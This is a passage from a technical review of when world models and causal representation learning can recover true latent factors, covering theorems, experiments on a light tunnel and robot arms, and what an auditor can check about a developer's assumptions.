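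Gaussian factors alone are not enough for the first theorem either. Suppose a factor flips its sign at every step while it lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise stays constant. Its distribution remains Gaussian, but it doesn't follow the equation for z′.

### When training is not perfect

Real training stops short of the optimum. Let δ be the amount by which the alignment loss exceeds the lowest value possible for latents with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the latents' covariance matrix is from the identity. Klindt and colleagues prove that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

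E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

Moving one unit of variance from degree one to a higher degree raises the loss by at least 2(ρ − ρ²) = 2ρ(1 − ρ), so an excess loss of δ allows at most D units of nonlinear variance. The second term accounts for any stretching or skewing in the linear part.

With δ = 0.01, ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.01/0.18 ≈ 0.056 and the bound is 0.056 + 0.106² ≈ 0.067. The bound applies to the total squared error over all the latents. With two factors, whose variances add up to 2, it is about 3% of the total variance.

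The same δ gives a much weaker guarantee when frames are nearly identical. At ρ = 0.99, the bound rises to about 0.81. But the lowest possible loss is also ten times smaller there, so a gap of 0.01 represents much poorer training. If training comes within a fraction r of the lowest loss, D is about rN/ρ, which falls slightly as ρ rises. Computing δ requires the true ρ, which a developer knows for a simulator but not for ordinary video.

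### Planning with rotated latents

A planner can work in the learned latents without knowing the rotation Q if its costs don't change under rotation. Suppose the robot's goal is a photograph of the room as it should look, and the cost is the squared distance between the final latents and those of the photograph. Rotating both sets of latents leaves this distance unchanged. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best plan in the learned space is then also the best in the true space, at the same cost.

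A cost function that depends on only one factor may not carry over to the learned latents. Suppose the box should stand one standard deviation further away than usual and the lighting doesn't matter, so the true cost is (z₁ − 1)². If an engineer applies the same formula to the latent (z₁ + z₂)/√2, the planner can reach zero cost by leaving the box at its usual distance and making the room 1.41 standard deviations brighter. The appendix counts many such formulas as safe if the engineer writes them "in the learned coordinates", but this only guarantees that the planner minimizes some cost function of the true factors, which may not be the intended one.

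The theorem also takes the effects of actions as given. It shows that the encoder does not distort them, but the model still has to learn them.

### How well recovery worked

In simulations with Gaussian factors, a regression from the latents to the true factors had an R² above 0.999 for every size tested from 2 to 2,048 latents. With 4,096 latents and batches of 256 samples, R² fell to 0.66, but increasing the batch size to 1,024 restored it to 0.999. The task was relatively easy, since the encoder had the same kind of invertible layers as the mixing function and a linear regression on the raw observations already reached an R² of 0.73 to 0.78.

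The relative weight of the two loss terms also mattered. In two-dimensional tests, when SIGReg made up half of the loss, the encoder produced Gaussian latents that carried almost no information about the factors.

A harder test used images of Reacher, a simulated robot arm whose shoulder and wrist angles are the true factors. When the researchers sampled the angles to fit the theory, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. They then took the angles from 10,000 episodes in which a trained policy moved the arm. The table shows R² in both directions for different gaps between frames.

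| Frames apart | ρ of shoulder and wrist | Latents predicted from angles | Shoulder predicted from latents | Wrist predicted from latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 and 0.999 | −0.39 | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.997 and 0.991 | −0.05 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.992 and 0.982 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.981 and 0.963 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.915 and 0.863 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

A linear function of the angles explained at most half of the variance in the latents. With frames eight apart, a linear probe could still predict both angles fairly well from the latents, so the latents still contained the state, but they were far from a rotated copy of it.

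The trained policy broke several assumptions at once. The wrist favoured two positions, and the shoulder sometimes turned so far that different angles produced the same image. The joints also changed at different rates. At eight frames apart, the condition on rates fails because 0.992² ≈ 0.984 is greater than 0.982. Recovery was still best at that spacing, which suggests that the rates were not the main problem. The researchers also scored every encoder on images with Gaussian angles, which differed from the policy's images. That difference may explain some of the drop, but the experiment cannot separate the causes.

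Klindt and colleagues also drew straight lines between pairs of scenes in the latent space and looked up the nearest stored image at each step. The resulting paths were about as straight as those planned with the true angles when the encoder was trained on Gaussian data, but longer when it was trained on the policy's data. No robot followed these paths, so the test concerns the shape of the latent space rather than control.

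Nobody knows the true factors behind natural photographs, so the test for them was whether linear probes could detect features that people had annotated. Probes on LeJEPA's latents averaged 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That was the highest average among the encoders compared, but it is weak evidence that the latents are linear in the factors behind a photograph.

They suggest collecting training data with something closer to a random walk than a goal-directed policy. Random actions are also important for learning what actions do.

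### Learning what actions do

A robot needs to predict what would happen if it acted differently. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, extend the Gaussian analysis to a state that responds to actions:

z_{t+1} = A z_t + B a_t + noise.

The matrix A describes how the state evolves, and B describes the effect of the action a_t. The state and action are jointly Gaussian under the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. The encoder must again produce standard Gaussian latents, but a learned predictor F now predicts the next latents from the current latents and the action.

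Their main theorem has two conditions. The first concerns the representation. Let R be the covariance matrix of A z_t + B a_t, the predictable part of the next state. Its eigenvalues give the share of variance that is predictable in each direction of the latent space. The representation margin is

λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)²,

and it must be positive. As before, the danger is that a nonlinear function of an easily predicted factor is more predictable than another factor. If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, it is negative, and the theorem gives no guarantee. Without actions, the eigenvalues are the squares of the factors' correlations, and this becomes the condition that the smallest ρ must exceed the square of the largest.

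The second condition concerns the transition margin, which is the smallest conditional variance of the action, in any direction, given the state. If both margins are positive and F is continuous, every optimal model recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection Q, and its predictor gives Q(Az + Ba) for every state and action, including combinations that the policy rarely produced.

To see why the second condition matters, suppose the box's distance follows z_{t+1} = 0.9z_t + 0.3a_t + noise, where a_t is the strength of a push. The behaviour policy always pushes the box back towards its usual place, with a_t = −z_t. The recordings therefore show only that the next distance averages 0.6z_t. A model in which pushing has no effect and the box drifts back by itself fits the recordings perfectly.

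Now let the policy be slightly random:

a_t = −√(1 − σ²) z_t + σ · (fresh Gaussian noise).

With σ = 0.1, the transition margin is σ² = 0.01, which is positive, so the true model is the only optimal one. Its average squared error is 0.6373, all of it from unpredictable noise. The best model in which pushing does nothing has an error of 0.6382, only 0.0009 higher, because the pushes deviate so little from what the distance alone would predict.

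If the robot then tries pushes whose deviations have variance one, the rival's excess error becomes 0.09, which is 100 times larger. Zhang and colleagues prove in general that, for any excess error on the behaviour policy's own data, there is a predictor whose error on such alternative actions is larger by a factor of one over the transition margin, here 1/σ². This predictor is constructed to err in the worst direction for a given policy. The result shows that a predictor with low training error can make such mistakes, but not that training will produce one that does.

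They also prove that, after imperfect training, the representation error grows at most in proportion to the encoder's excess loss divided by the representation margin. Unlike the LeJEPA bound, this one contains an unspecified constant, so a developer can't use it to calculate the maximum error.

The experiments used two-dimensional states and six values of σ between 0 and 1. With σ = 0, models predicted the behaviour policy's own transitions accurately but made large errors on other actions, and this could happen even when they recovered the state almost perfectly. More random policies reduced the errors on other actions. When a planner chose among 210 action sequences, its choice ended much closer to the goal if the model had been trained on more varied actions. The smallest non-zero σ tested was 0.2, so the factor of 100 comes from the theorem, not from a measurement.

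In a separate test of the representation margin, recovery improved smoothly as the less predictable direction became more predictable, with no jump where the margin crossed zero. The condition is sufficient for recovery, but models can apparently recover the latent states well without meeting it.

### Removing the rotation

A model that meets both these conditions may still mix distance and brightness in every latent, and no test of the latents' Gaussian distribution would detect the mixing. But rotating the latents changes how the pixels depend on each one, and *DSReg* uses this to choose among the rotations.

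Zheng and colleagues define the dependency footprint of a latent as the set of observed variables it affects in at least some scenes. Suppose the box slides on a short rail, so that its edges can cross only 2,500 of an image's 10,000 pixels, while the lamp affects all of them. Together, the true factors have 2,500 + 10,000 = 12,500 dependencies. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, both affect every pixel, and the count rises to 20,000. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

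The theorem requires every factor to have a different footprint, but one footprint may lie entirely inside another, as the box's does here. This requirement is weaker than the earlier sparsity conditions on the mixing function, which do not hold when a lamp lights the whole scene.

When footprints are nested, it is essential that the remaining ambiguity is only a rotation. If the lamp latent included a little of the box's distance, it would still affect the same 10,000 pixels. But a rotation keeps the latents perpendicular, so the box latent would have to include some brightness, and its footprint would grow from 2,500 pixels to 10,000. If the ambiguity were an arbitrary linear map, the lamp latent could include distance without enlarging either footprint.

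The second requirement is that the effects of different factors on the same observed variable never cancel in a fixed proportion. The linear sensors x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂ do not meet this requirement, because both factors affect x₁ equally in every scene, and a 45-degree rotation still gives three dependencies. If the first sensor measures z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, the effect of each factor varies with the other, and the same rotation raises the count to four. A lamp that multiplies the light reflected by a box also meets the requirement. The weaker condition on footprints therefore also requires nonlinearity.

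Under both conditions, if the representation is already correct up to a rotation or reflection, the count is lowest only when each latent equals one true factor, up to sign and order. No scale factor remains because all the variables have variance one.

In practice, DSReg leaves the trained encoder unchanged. It fits local linear regressions from the latents to the observations around a sample of scenes, to estimate how strongly each observed variable responds to each latent. It then searches for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these responses. It needs the original observations, but no decoder or labels. The theorem is about the number of dependencies, but the sum also depends on their size, so minimising the sum can in principle select a different rotation from minimising the number. In the tests where Zheng and colleagues compared the two, minimising the number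 did at least as well.

Two factors can easily have the same footprint. If a ball can roll anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions eventually affect all the same pixels, and so does the position of a second ball that moves just as freely. The theorem then doesn't apply to raw pixels, although the size of the responses may still help the practical method. In a simulation where two factors had identical footprints, DSReg found the plane they span but could not separate them within it.

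DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly where the footprints differed, even by a single observed variable. Standard methods that use only the latents, such as linear ICA, failed on the same representations. With encoders trained on images of simple rendered scenes, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved results on all six tests of whether another program could work with just a few latents, for instance to edit one property of a scene or control one object.

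All of this evidence comes from simulated or rendered scenes, many of which the researchers designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. DSReg also relies on LeJEPA to recover the true latents up to a rotation. On the Reacher trajectories, a linear function of the angles explained at most half of the latents' variance, so no rotation of the latents could have recovered the angles exactly.

### Recovering only what a task needs

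A robot that parks beside a box needs to know the box's position but not the room's brightness. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) aim to identify the latents relevant to a task as a group. Their theorem allows any smooth, invertible mixing function, and it allows factors that are not Gaussian and that influence one another. But it recovers the group only as a block, so each of the robot's two position latents could still mix the box's distance and sideways position.

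The learner observes a variable for each task, such as whether the robot has parked correctly, and favours the model in which the tasks depend on the fewest latents. The paper shows that without this preference, a model links each task to at least as many latents as the task needs, possibly including irrelevant ones. The paper describes its result as requiring no additional information, but the task variables play much the same role as the labels and other side information in earlier theorems.

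The model with the fewest links is not always correct. Suppose a task depends only on the area of a box's front, its width times its height. A model could store the area in a single latent and use fewer links than the two in the true description. One of the theorem's conditions excludes such shortcuts by requiring, roughly, that no change of latents can hide a dependency that varies from scene to scene. It would be hard to know whether this condition holds for a practical task.

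The same paper proves when a learner can work out which parts of a recording belong to which task. It treats a task as a joint result of actions at several times, and allows tasks to overlap, stop and resume. Two segments belong to the same task exactly when their states remain dependent after we account for the task variable and the neighbouring states.

In simulations where a fifth of the latents mattered to a task, the learned group predicted those latents well and the others poorly. When adding glasses or a hat to generated pictures of cats, the sparse model left other features mostly unchanged, while the model without the sparsity preference also changed the cat's colour. That comparison was visual, because nobody knows the true latents of the pictures.

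### When two models are equivalent for a purpose

Kori and Russo propose choosing which ambiguity to accept based on what the model is for. They split a causal world model into parts, including the encoder, the description of how objects relate, the response to actions, and the utility function that scores outcomes. Each part may have its own ambiguity, but the parts have to fit together.

Two models lead to equally good decisions only if a single translation between their states preserves the dynamics, the effects of actions and the utilities. For example, if two models store the red and blue blocks in opposite slots, they lead to the same pushes only if the second model also swaps the targets of the robot's actions and the blocks named in the goal. If it swaps the blocks but not the actions, a command to push the red block moves the blue one. A rotation of the states meets this condition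 when the goal is a photograph, but not when someone specifies the utility for one latent without translating it.

Observational data are often consistent with several causal graphs, which can imply different effects for the same action. Kori and Russo therefore treat this ambiguity as acceptable for describing dependencies but not necessarily for planning. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

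They also state when a prediction that takes an action as input describes the effect of that action. Every relevant action must have some chance of occurring in each state, which a positive transition margin ensures in the Gaussian model, and no hidden cause may affect both the action and the outcome. Suppose an operator reads the weather forecast and turns the lamp down shortly before the sun comes out. A world model that never sees the forecast could learn to predict a brighter room whenever the lamp is turned down. It would predict the operator's recordings well, but a robot that used it to brighten the room on a cloudy day would turn the lamp down and make the room darker.

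## Do the methods recover known factors in a real system?

Most scores reported so far come from simulators, which researchers often designed to meet the assumptions of their own theorems. Brain recordings and natural photographs are real, but nobody knows their true factors. A direct test needs a real system in which the experimenter sets the factors. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three published methods on an optical device of this kind, and none achieved its goal.

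### A tunnel with five inputs

The device is a version of the light tunnel described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A light source with red, green and blue LEDs sits at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarisers, filters that transmit light vibrating along one axis, before reaching a camera. Other sensors measure the light at three points, the current the light source draws, and the polarisers' angles. The five true factors are the three brightness settings and the two angles. A computer sets them all, so their values are known for every image.

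The physics is simple. Pixel values are roughly linear in the brightness settings until the camera overexposes. The polarisers scale the light by about cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. Different settings always produce different images, as most identifiability theorems require. A small network trained on 5,000 labelled images predicted the factors with an R² of 0.976, so the images contain the information needed to recover them.

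The tunnel still doesn't fully match the theory's assumptions. The LEDs flicker 2,000 times a second, the sensors add noise, and the polarisers change how strong this noise is at the camera. The same settings therefore give slightly different images, and the differences don't behave like independent noise added to a fixed image. Many theorems assume no noise, or only additive noise. Tests in the tunnel show how much worse a method performs when such an assumption is only approximately true.

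It can't test assumptions about the causal structure. The red LED has no physical influence on the green one, so Gamella and colleagues created the dependence by drawing the settings from a structural causal model on a computer and sending them to the device. The causal graph was therefore synthetic, and they chose it to suit each method.

They also fed the same settings to a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. If a method works on the simulated data but fails on the real data, it probably fails because it makes a false assumption about the mixing function. If it fails on both, noise can't be the main problem. The table shows averages over five training runs for two of the methods.

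| Method and score | Real tunnel | Simulator | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional method: MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Interventional method: errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS: average R² between each factor and its own latents | 0.092 | 0.120 | 1 |
| CITRIS: highest R² between a factor and another factor's latents | 0.620 | 0.636 | Near 0 |

### A method that failed only on real images

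Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues proposed the interventional method in 2023 for linear Gaussian latents and nonlinear mixing. It received 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for each of five interventions, which shifted the mean of one factor at a time.

The method recovered the factors fairly well from the simulated images but not from the real ones. Its MCC of 0.285 on the real images is very low for five factors, since a model that recovered one of them perfectly and learned nothing about the others would score 0.2. The estimated graphs also varied greatly between runs, even though the researchers gave the method the correct number of arrows. Tuning didn't help, as the recovery score ranged only from 0.18 to 0.36 across 54 combinations of hyperparameters.

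Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing. They suggest that the method must detect interventions in the latent space, which is a delicate statistical task even without noise. This is the study's clearest case of a false assumption causing a failure. However, the simulator also smooths out fine reflections from the polarisers' frames, so noise is not the only difference between the two datasets. Adding realistic noise to the simulated images would be a cleaner test.

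### Colours but not angles

The second method, which Yao, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023, recovers the factors that several sensors share. The camera images depend on all five factors. A second view combines the first two pairs of light readings with the electrical current and depends only on the three colours. The third and fourth views are the two angle sensors' readings. Comparing the images with the second view should therefore recover the colours as a block, and comparing them with an angle sensor's readings should recover that angle.

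The method recovered the colours reasonably well. With good hyperparameters, R² was about 0.81 for red, 0.70 for green and 0.88 for blue. For the angles, R² was usually between 0.3 and 0.5. These scores average the results of two encoders, one for the images and one for the angle sensor. The sensor's reading is almost perfectly correlated with the angle, so an encoder that copied it would bring the average to about 0.5 even if the image encoder learned nothing.

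Results on the simulated data were similar, so noise doesn't explain the failure. The encoders were also powerful enough. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it predicted the angles with an R² of 0.993, and the encoders for the angle sensors reached 0.998. They suspect the image encoder missed the angles because their effect on the pictures is subtle. This is plausible because, by the dimming formula, angles of 10° and 40° dim the light by the same factor as angles of 50° and 80°, so an encoder must use fainter clues to tell these settings apart.

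The labelled test shows that the network can represent the right answer, but not that the unsupervised training objective favours it. One could check this by computing the unsupervised loss of the encoders trained with labels. If it were lower than the loss reached by unsupervised training, the failure would come from the optimisation. If it were higher, the objective would favour a wrong answer on these data.

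The method should also discard the factors that the views don't share, but its scores on this are hard to interpret. When it compared the images with the colour sensors, R² for the second angle was about 0.6. Some of that score must come from correlation, because the causal model made the angles depend statistically on the colours.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, propose a score called T-MEX that addresses this problem. They test whether each latent and each factor are still dependent once all the other factors are known, and count the results that differ from what the method's theory predicts. A latent that predicts an angle only because it contains the colours would pass, while one that contains additional information about the angle would not. Even a perfect encoder won't always score zero, because with five factors and five latents, 20 pairs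 should be independent, and tests at the 5% level would produce up to one false alarm on average. T-MEX also requires the true values of the factors, which the tunnel supplies.

### A failure without a diagnosis

CITRIS did worst. It learns from a sequence of observations and a list of the factors that were deliberately changed at each step. Gamella and colleagues gave it 100,000 observations. Red followed a random walk, green moved towards red, and blue moved towards green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer also reset one randomly chosen factor.

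The latents that CITRIS assigned to a factor predicted it poorly, and latents assigned to other factors sometimes predicted it much better. Correlation between the factors can't explain this, because the researchers scored the model on separate data in which the factors were independent. The result was nearly the same on simulated images, and a network trained with labels predicted the factors from the real images with an R² of 0.914.

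Gamella and colleagues tried a different prior, the correct number of latents, a fixed assignment of latents to factors, and twice as many passes through the data, but none of these helped. A wider search over hyperparameters raised the average R² for the assigned latents to 0.19 at best. The original CITRIS experiments had used the true factors to choose among models during training. Gamella and colleagues left this step out as unrealistic, but they saw no sign in the intermediate scores that it would have mattered.

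They could not identify the cause, but they suspect that a failure in one of CITRIS's many interacting parts, such as the encoder, spreads to the rest. They suggest a simpler test with only the three colours as factors.

### How much a failure shows

Gamella and colleagues consider only a negative result truly informative. They think a method that fails on a simple, tightly controlled system will probably fail on more complex ones, but that success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. A method could handle coloured light and polarisers perfectly and still fail when one object hides another, or when researchers did not design the causal structure.

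I think the argument from failure also needs qualification. Each theorem describes the best solution to a training problem, so a network that never finds that solution doesn't refute the theorem. The study also tested just one method from each family. A system with simple physics isn't necessarily easy to learn from, since moving a box across a picture may change the image much more visibly than turning a polariser does. Still, an engineer needs a trained encoder rather than a theorem, so these failures matter in practice whatever their cause.

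The researchers also had trouble finding public, tested code, and small implementation choices had large effects. For example, the interventional method failed whenever the noise terms in the causal model did not have a mean of zero. The researchers argue that theory is no longer the field's only bottleneck.

### Later work on the tunnel and on robot arms

Several papers use the tunnel to study prediction instead. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from the same collection to predict a light sensor's reading from the red setting while the polarisers' angles are hidden. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) and *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) test predictors under changed conditions. None of these tasks requires a model to recover the five inputs without labels.

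The most encouraging recent result on known physical factors comes from a simulated robot arm. *ROPES* (2025) examined whether intervening on a robot's actuators could make it possible to recover its joint angles from unlabeled camera images. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on rendered images from two cameras of an arm with six varying joints.

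The first experiment met all the assumptions of an existing theorem, including two perfect interventions per joint. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the environments and used them to estimate how each intervention changed the gradient of the log-density. They then trained an autoencoder to confine each change to one latent. Afterwards, they used 1,000 labelled samples to set the scale and zero point of each latent.

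The unsupervised method's typical error ranged from about 7° for the best joint to 27° for the worst. A supervised method trained with labels for 1% of the data did worse on all six joints. With labels for 5% (about 6,500 poses), it did better on four. With all the labels, its errors were between about 2° and 6°. Unsupervised recovery therefore worked to some extent but was far less accurate than full supervision.

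In their second experiment, Acartürk and colleagues used videos in which a controller moved mainly one joint but disturbed the others. They aimed only to recover the joint angles as a block. Their theorem allows soft interventions on several unknown targets if the interventions are varied enough and no variable outside the block influences one inside it. In the room with the window, intervening on brightness alone would not be enough, because the box's distance affects brightness.

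The videos violated these conditions. With 32 latents, those reserved for the joints still predicted the joint angles with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 when the model was trained only to reconstruct the images. This baseline is easy to beat, because nothing in its training directs information about the joints to the reserved latents. The R² also doesn't show whether the joints were separated from one another. Because the images were rendered with fixed lighting and background, neither experiment tests robustness to the sensor noise that seems to have made the interventional method fail in the tunnel.

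More varied simulations show that separating the factors remains difficult. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides physical scenes, such as a ball on a slope and light bending as it enters another material, in which the factors are known. In one comparison on this benchmark, *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* reports an R² of 0.92 for contrastive learning but an MCC of only 0.36.

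### Real data with partly known factors

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually know only some of the factors. Yao, Muller and Locatello wrote in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science* (2024) that they knew of no successful real-world application of causal representation learning. They applied it to climate data by treating the constants that govern a system as its latent variables. If two recordings share some of these constants, an encoder can recover the shared ones as a block, as with paired images.

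They tested this on a wind simulator with partly known factors and on real sea-surface temperatures, where the latents were meant to capture features related to latitude. Because the full set of true factors was unknown, they judged the model by how well it classified data from new conditions and estimated causal effects. The results agreed with existing climate research.

This agreement is only indirect evidence that the latents are correct. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* explains that a study adjusting for confounders (variables that affect both a treatment and its outcome) can use any invertible transformation of them, including one that mixes several. A model can therefore give the right causal effect without recovering any individual factor.

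Biology provides a more direct check, because laboratories record which batch each sample came from. Nelson and colleagues applied linear ICA to the latents of a large autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. This separated biological variation from batch effects (differences caused by how a batch was prepared or photographed) and substantially improved performance on new data. The result helps biologists, who want to ignore batch effects, but separating two broad sources of variation doesn't establish that each latent matches one biological factor.

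## Which assumptions can an auditor check or bring about?

Suppose a developer claims that an identifiability theorem applies to its world model, and an independent auditor has to judge the claim. The auditor usually can't compare the latents with the true factors, as Gamella and colleagues did in their light tunnel, because nobody knows all the true factors of a street or a warehouse. The auditor can instead examine the theorem's assumptions. The developer can make some of them true by how it collects data and trains the model. Data can show that others are false. Observations alone can't settle the rest.

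| Premise | Status | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions vary at random | The developer can arrange it | Inspect the code that chooses actions, and the logs |
| Each intervention sets one known variable | The developer can arrange it in a simulator | Inspect the simulator's code |
| Two sensors record the same state | The developer can arrange it | Check that a shared clock triggers both |
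| Training uses the theorem's objective | The developer can arrange it | Read the training code and measure the latents' distribution |
| The factors' distribution varies across environments | Data can refute it | Test whether the images differ between environments |
| The factors' distribution stays the same over time | Data can refute it | Compare early and late recordings |
| Training has reached the optimum | Data can refute it where the optimal loss is known | Compute the gap |
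| The true factors have a given distribution | Observations cannot settle it | Ask for a physical argument |
| No relevant factor is missing | Observations cannot settle it | Look for conditions that never changed during recording |
| The mixing function is invertible | Observations cannot settle it | Look for different states that give the same image |

Kori and Russo argue that a guarantee only makes sense for a particular component of a world model, so the auditor needs a separate list of assumptions for each component. The encoder may meet its assumptions while the component that predicts the effects of actions does not.

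### Premises that a developer can arrange

Random actions are the clearest example of an assumption that an auditor can check or bring about. If a random number generator sets the lamp, instead of an operator who has read the weather forecast, the weather can no longer confound the lamp's estimated effect. The auditor can also check in the logs whether the actions varied enough for the transition margin of Zhang and colleagues to be positive. But the generator randomises only the command, so if a worn motor doesn't respond to weak commands, the model learns the effect of the command and not of the movement.

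In a simulator, a developer can set each variable in turn at random, independently of its causes. The resulting guarantee applies to the simulator's images but not automatically to those from a real camera, which has a different mixing function. Scores for how well a model recovers the simulator's variables also rest on assumptions, as Joshi and colleagues showed for the mean correlation coefficient (MCC).

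LeJEPA's training objective pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution, and an auditor can measure whether it succeeded. But the auditor can't conclude from this that the true factors are Gaussian, because the objective has the same effect on the latents whether or not the factors are Gaussian.

### Premises that data can refute

Data may be able to refute an assumption but not confirm it. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) explains this difference for health records, where researchers want to separate a patient's physiology from the way hospitals deliver care. It notes that an assumption may have observable consequences that data could contradict, yet a model in which the assumption is false may fit the same data equally well. The paper also proves that data can refute two of its assumptions jointly, even though one of them cannot be tested alone.

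If a fixed camera's images from January and June have different distributions, an auditor can rule out the assumption that both the factors' distribution and the mixing function stayed the same. The comparison doesn't show which one changed, since the cause could be, for example, dust on the lens. Methods such as time-contrastive learning need the distribution of factors to vary across environments. The developer has no useful variation if the images' distribution is the same in every environment, but even a difference may come from the camera rather than the factors.

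The gap to the optimal loss is informative only if the auditor knows the optimum. In the Gaussian world of Klindt and colleagues, the lowest possible alignment loss is 2(1 − ρ)N, where ρ is the factors' correlation between frames and N is the number of factors. With two factors, a loss of 0.4 is optimal if ρ = 0.9 but twice the optimum if ρ = 0.95. Estimating ρ from the learned latents would make the test circular. For latents with variance one, the loss is always 2(1 − r)N, where r is the latents' average correlation between frames, so the estimated gap would be zero for any encoder.

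Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a test that doesn't require the true state. They run the model forward under a recorded sequence of actions and compare the predicted latents with those the encoder computes from the later images. In a deterministic environment, a model with the right dynamics scores 100% at every horizon. On a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, TD-MPC2 scored only 29.6% ten steps ahead when it learned from images. Across their tests, models trained for a task could earn high rewards despite such inaccurate predictions. A high score is also weak evidence that the model has the right dynamics, since latents that barely change are easy to predict.

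In a noisy environment, even the correct model scores below 100%. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) studies a factor that keeps 0.9 of its value at each step and receives fresh noise with variance one. The best prediction has a mean squared error of about 1 at one step ahead and about 5.1 at sixteen steps. The factor's total variance is about 5.3, so the correct model would score about 3% at sixteen steps. An auditor therefore has to know how much of the future is predictable before treating a low score as a failure.

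### Premises that observations cannot settle

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone can't show whether the real factors are Gaussian. If we replace a Gaussian factor with its cube and have the mixing function take the cube root before rendering, every video stays the same. They argue that factors that combine many small influences tend towards a Gaussian, but describe this as an argument, not evidence.

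A missing factor may leave no trace in the data. If the lighting never changed during recording, for example, nothing in the data shows that brightness is a factor. A missing factor can also be a common cause of two others, which could make it look as if one influences the other. For example, a work schedule might determine both where people leave the box and how they set the lamp. Randomising the robot's actions doesn't remove this problem, because the schedule still affects both variables.

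Assumptions about the mixing function are easier to test with access to the physical system. Gamella and colleagues consider them the easiest assumptions to test, but they could set every input of their tunnel and photograph the result. An auditor who has only the developer's recordings can't do this, but with a test track they could place objects in chosen positions and look for two arrangements that give the same image.

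### Agreement between retrained models

A developer can also retrain the model from a different random seed and run both encoders on the same inputs. The developer then finds the transformation that best maps one set of latents to the other and measures the remaining distance. The permitted transformations should match the ambiguity in the theorem. For example, if the theorem shows that the latents can be recovered up to a rotation, the comparison should allow only rotations.

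Nelson and colleagues define precisely what such a comparison can establish. Let f_θ be the encoder with parameters θ, and let H be the set of permitted transformations. The latents are statistically identifiable up to an error ε if, for any two parameter settings θ and θ′ that minimise the expected loss, some h in H satisfies

‖f_θ − h∘f_θ′‖ ≤ ε.

They are structurally identifiable up to ε if, for every such θ, some h in H satisfies

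‖h∘f_θ − u‖ ≤ ε,

where u(x) gives the true factors behind the observation x. Only the second definition mentions the true factors, so retraining can't test it directly.

Both definitions use the largest distance over all inputs, whereas the experiments report the average, as a fraction of the latent space's diameter. For the two copies of Pythia-160M, this average was 0.219 after reordering alone and 0.150 after the best rotation and rescaling. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, it fell from 0.382 to 0.206. For a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, it fell from 0.197 to 0.109, and a general linear map reduced it to 0.036. The average can be small even when two models disagree badly on a few inputs, so an auditor concerned with rare events should also look at the largest differences.

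To explain such agreement, Nelson and colleagues prove that ε is at most proportional to √(2L + L²) if the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so even mild distortion weakens the guarantee considerably. They note that L is hard to measure in real networks. The theorem assumes very little about how the data arose, so it applies widely but can't connect the latents to the true factors. To make that connection, they also assume that the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, that the true mixing function nearly preserves distances, and that reconstruction is perfect.

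Their example of a stable but wrong answer is a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. If y = x² and x is uniform between 0 and 1, every analyst who fits a line to enough data gets y = x − 1/6. Similarly, every well-trained run of the linear VAE in the two-sensor example returns the latent 0.53z₁ + 0.85z₂, up to sign and order, and none returns the distance z₁.

Disagreement between runs is more useful to an auditor. If two runs were each within ε of the true factors after some rotation, then some rotation would bring them within 2ε of each other. So if the best rotation still leaves them 0.2 apart, at least one run is 0.1 or more away from the true factors under any rotation.

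### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Consider a camera that faces a parked car. In state z_a a pedestrian stands behind the car, and in state z_b nobody does. If the car hides the pedestrian completely, both states give the same image, so g(z_a) = g(z_b). Then

f(g(z_a)) = f(g(z_b))

for every encoder f, because an encoder that receives the same input twice must return the same output. No encoder of single frames can separate the two states, however large the network or the dataset.

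*Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) gives a similar example: corridors of different depths produce the same image when texture, motion and known sizes are absent. It treats identifiability as a question of whether the observations preserve the distinctions a task requires. The pedestrian matters to a system that decides when to brake, but not to one that counts parked cars. Zhang and colleagues assume an invertible mixing function to exclude this loss of information, so their guarantee doesn't cover the braking system.

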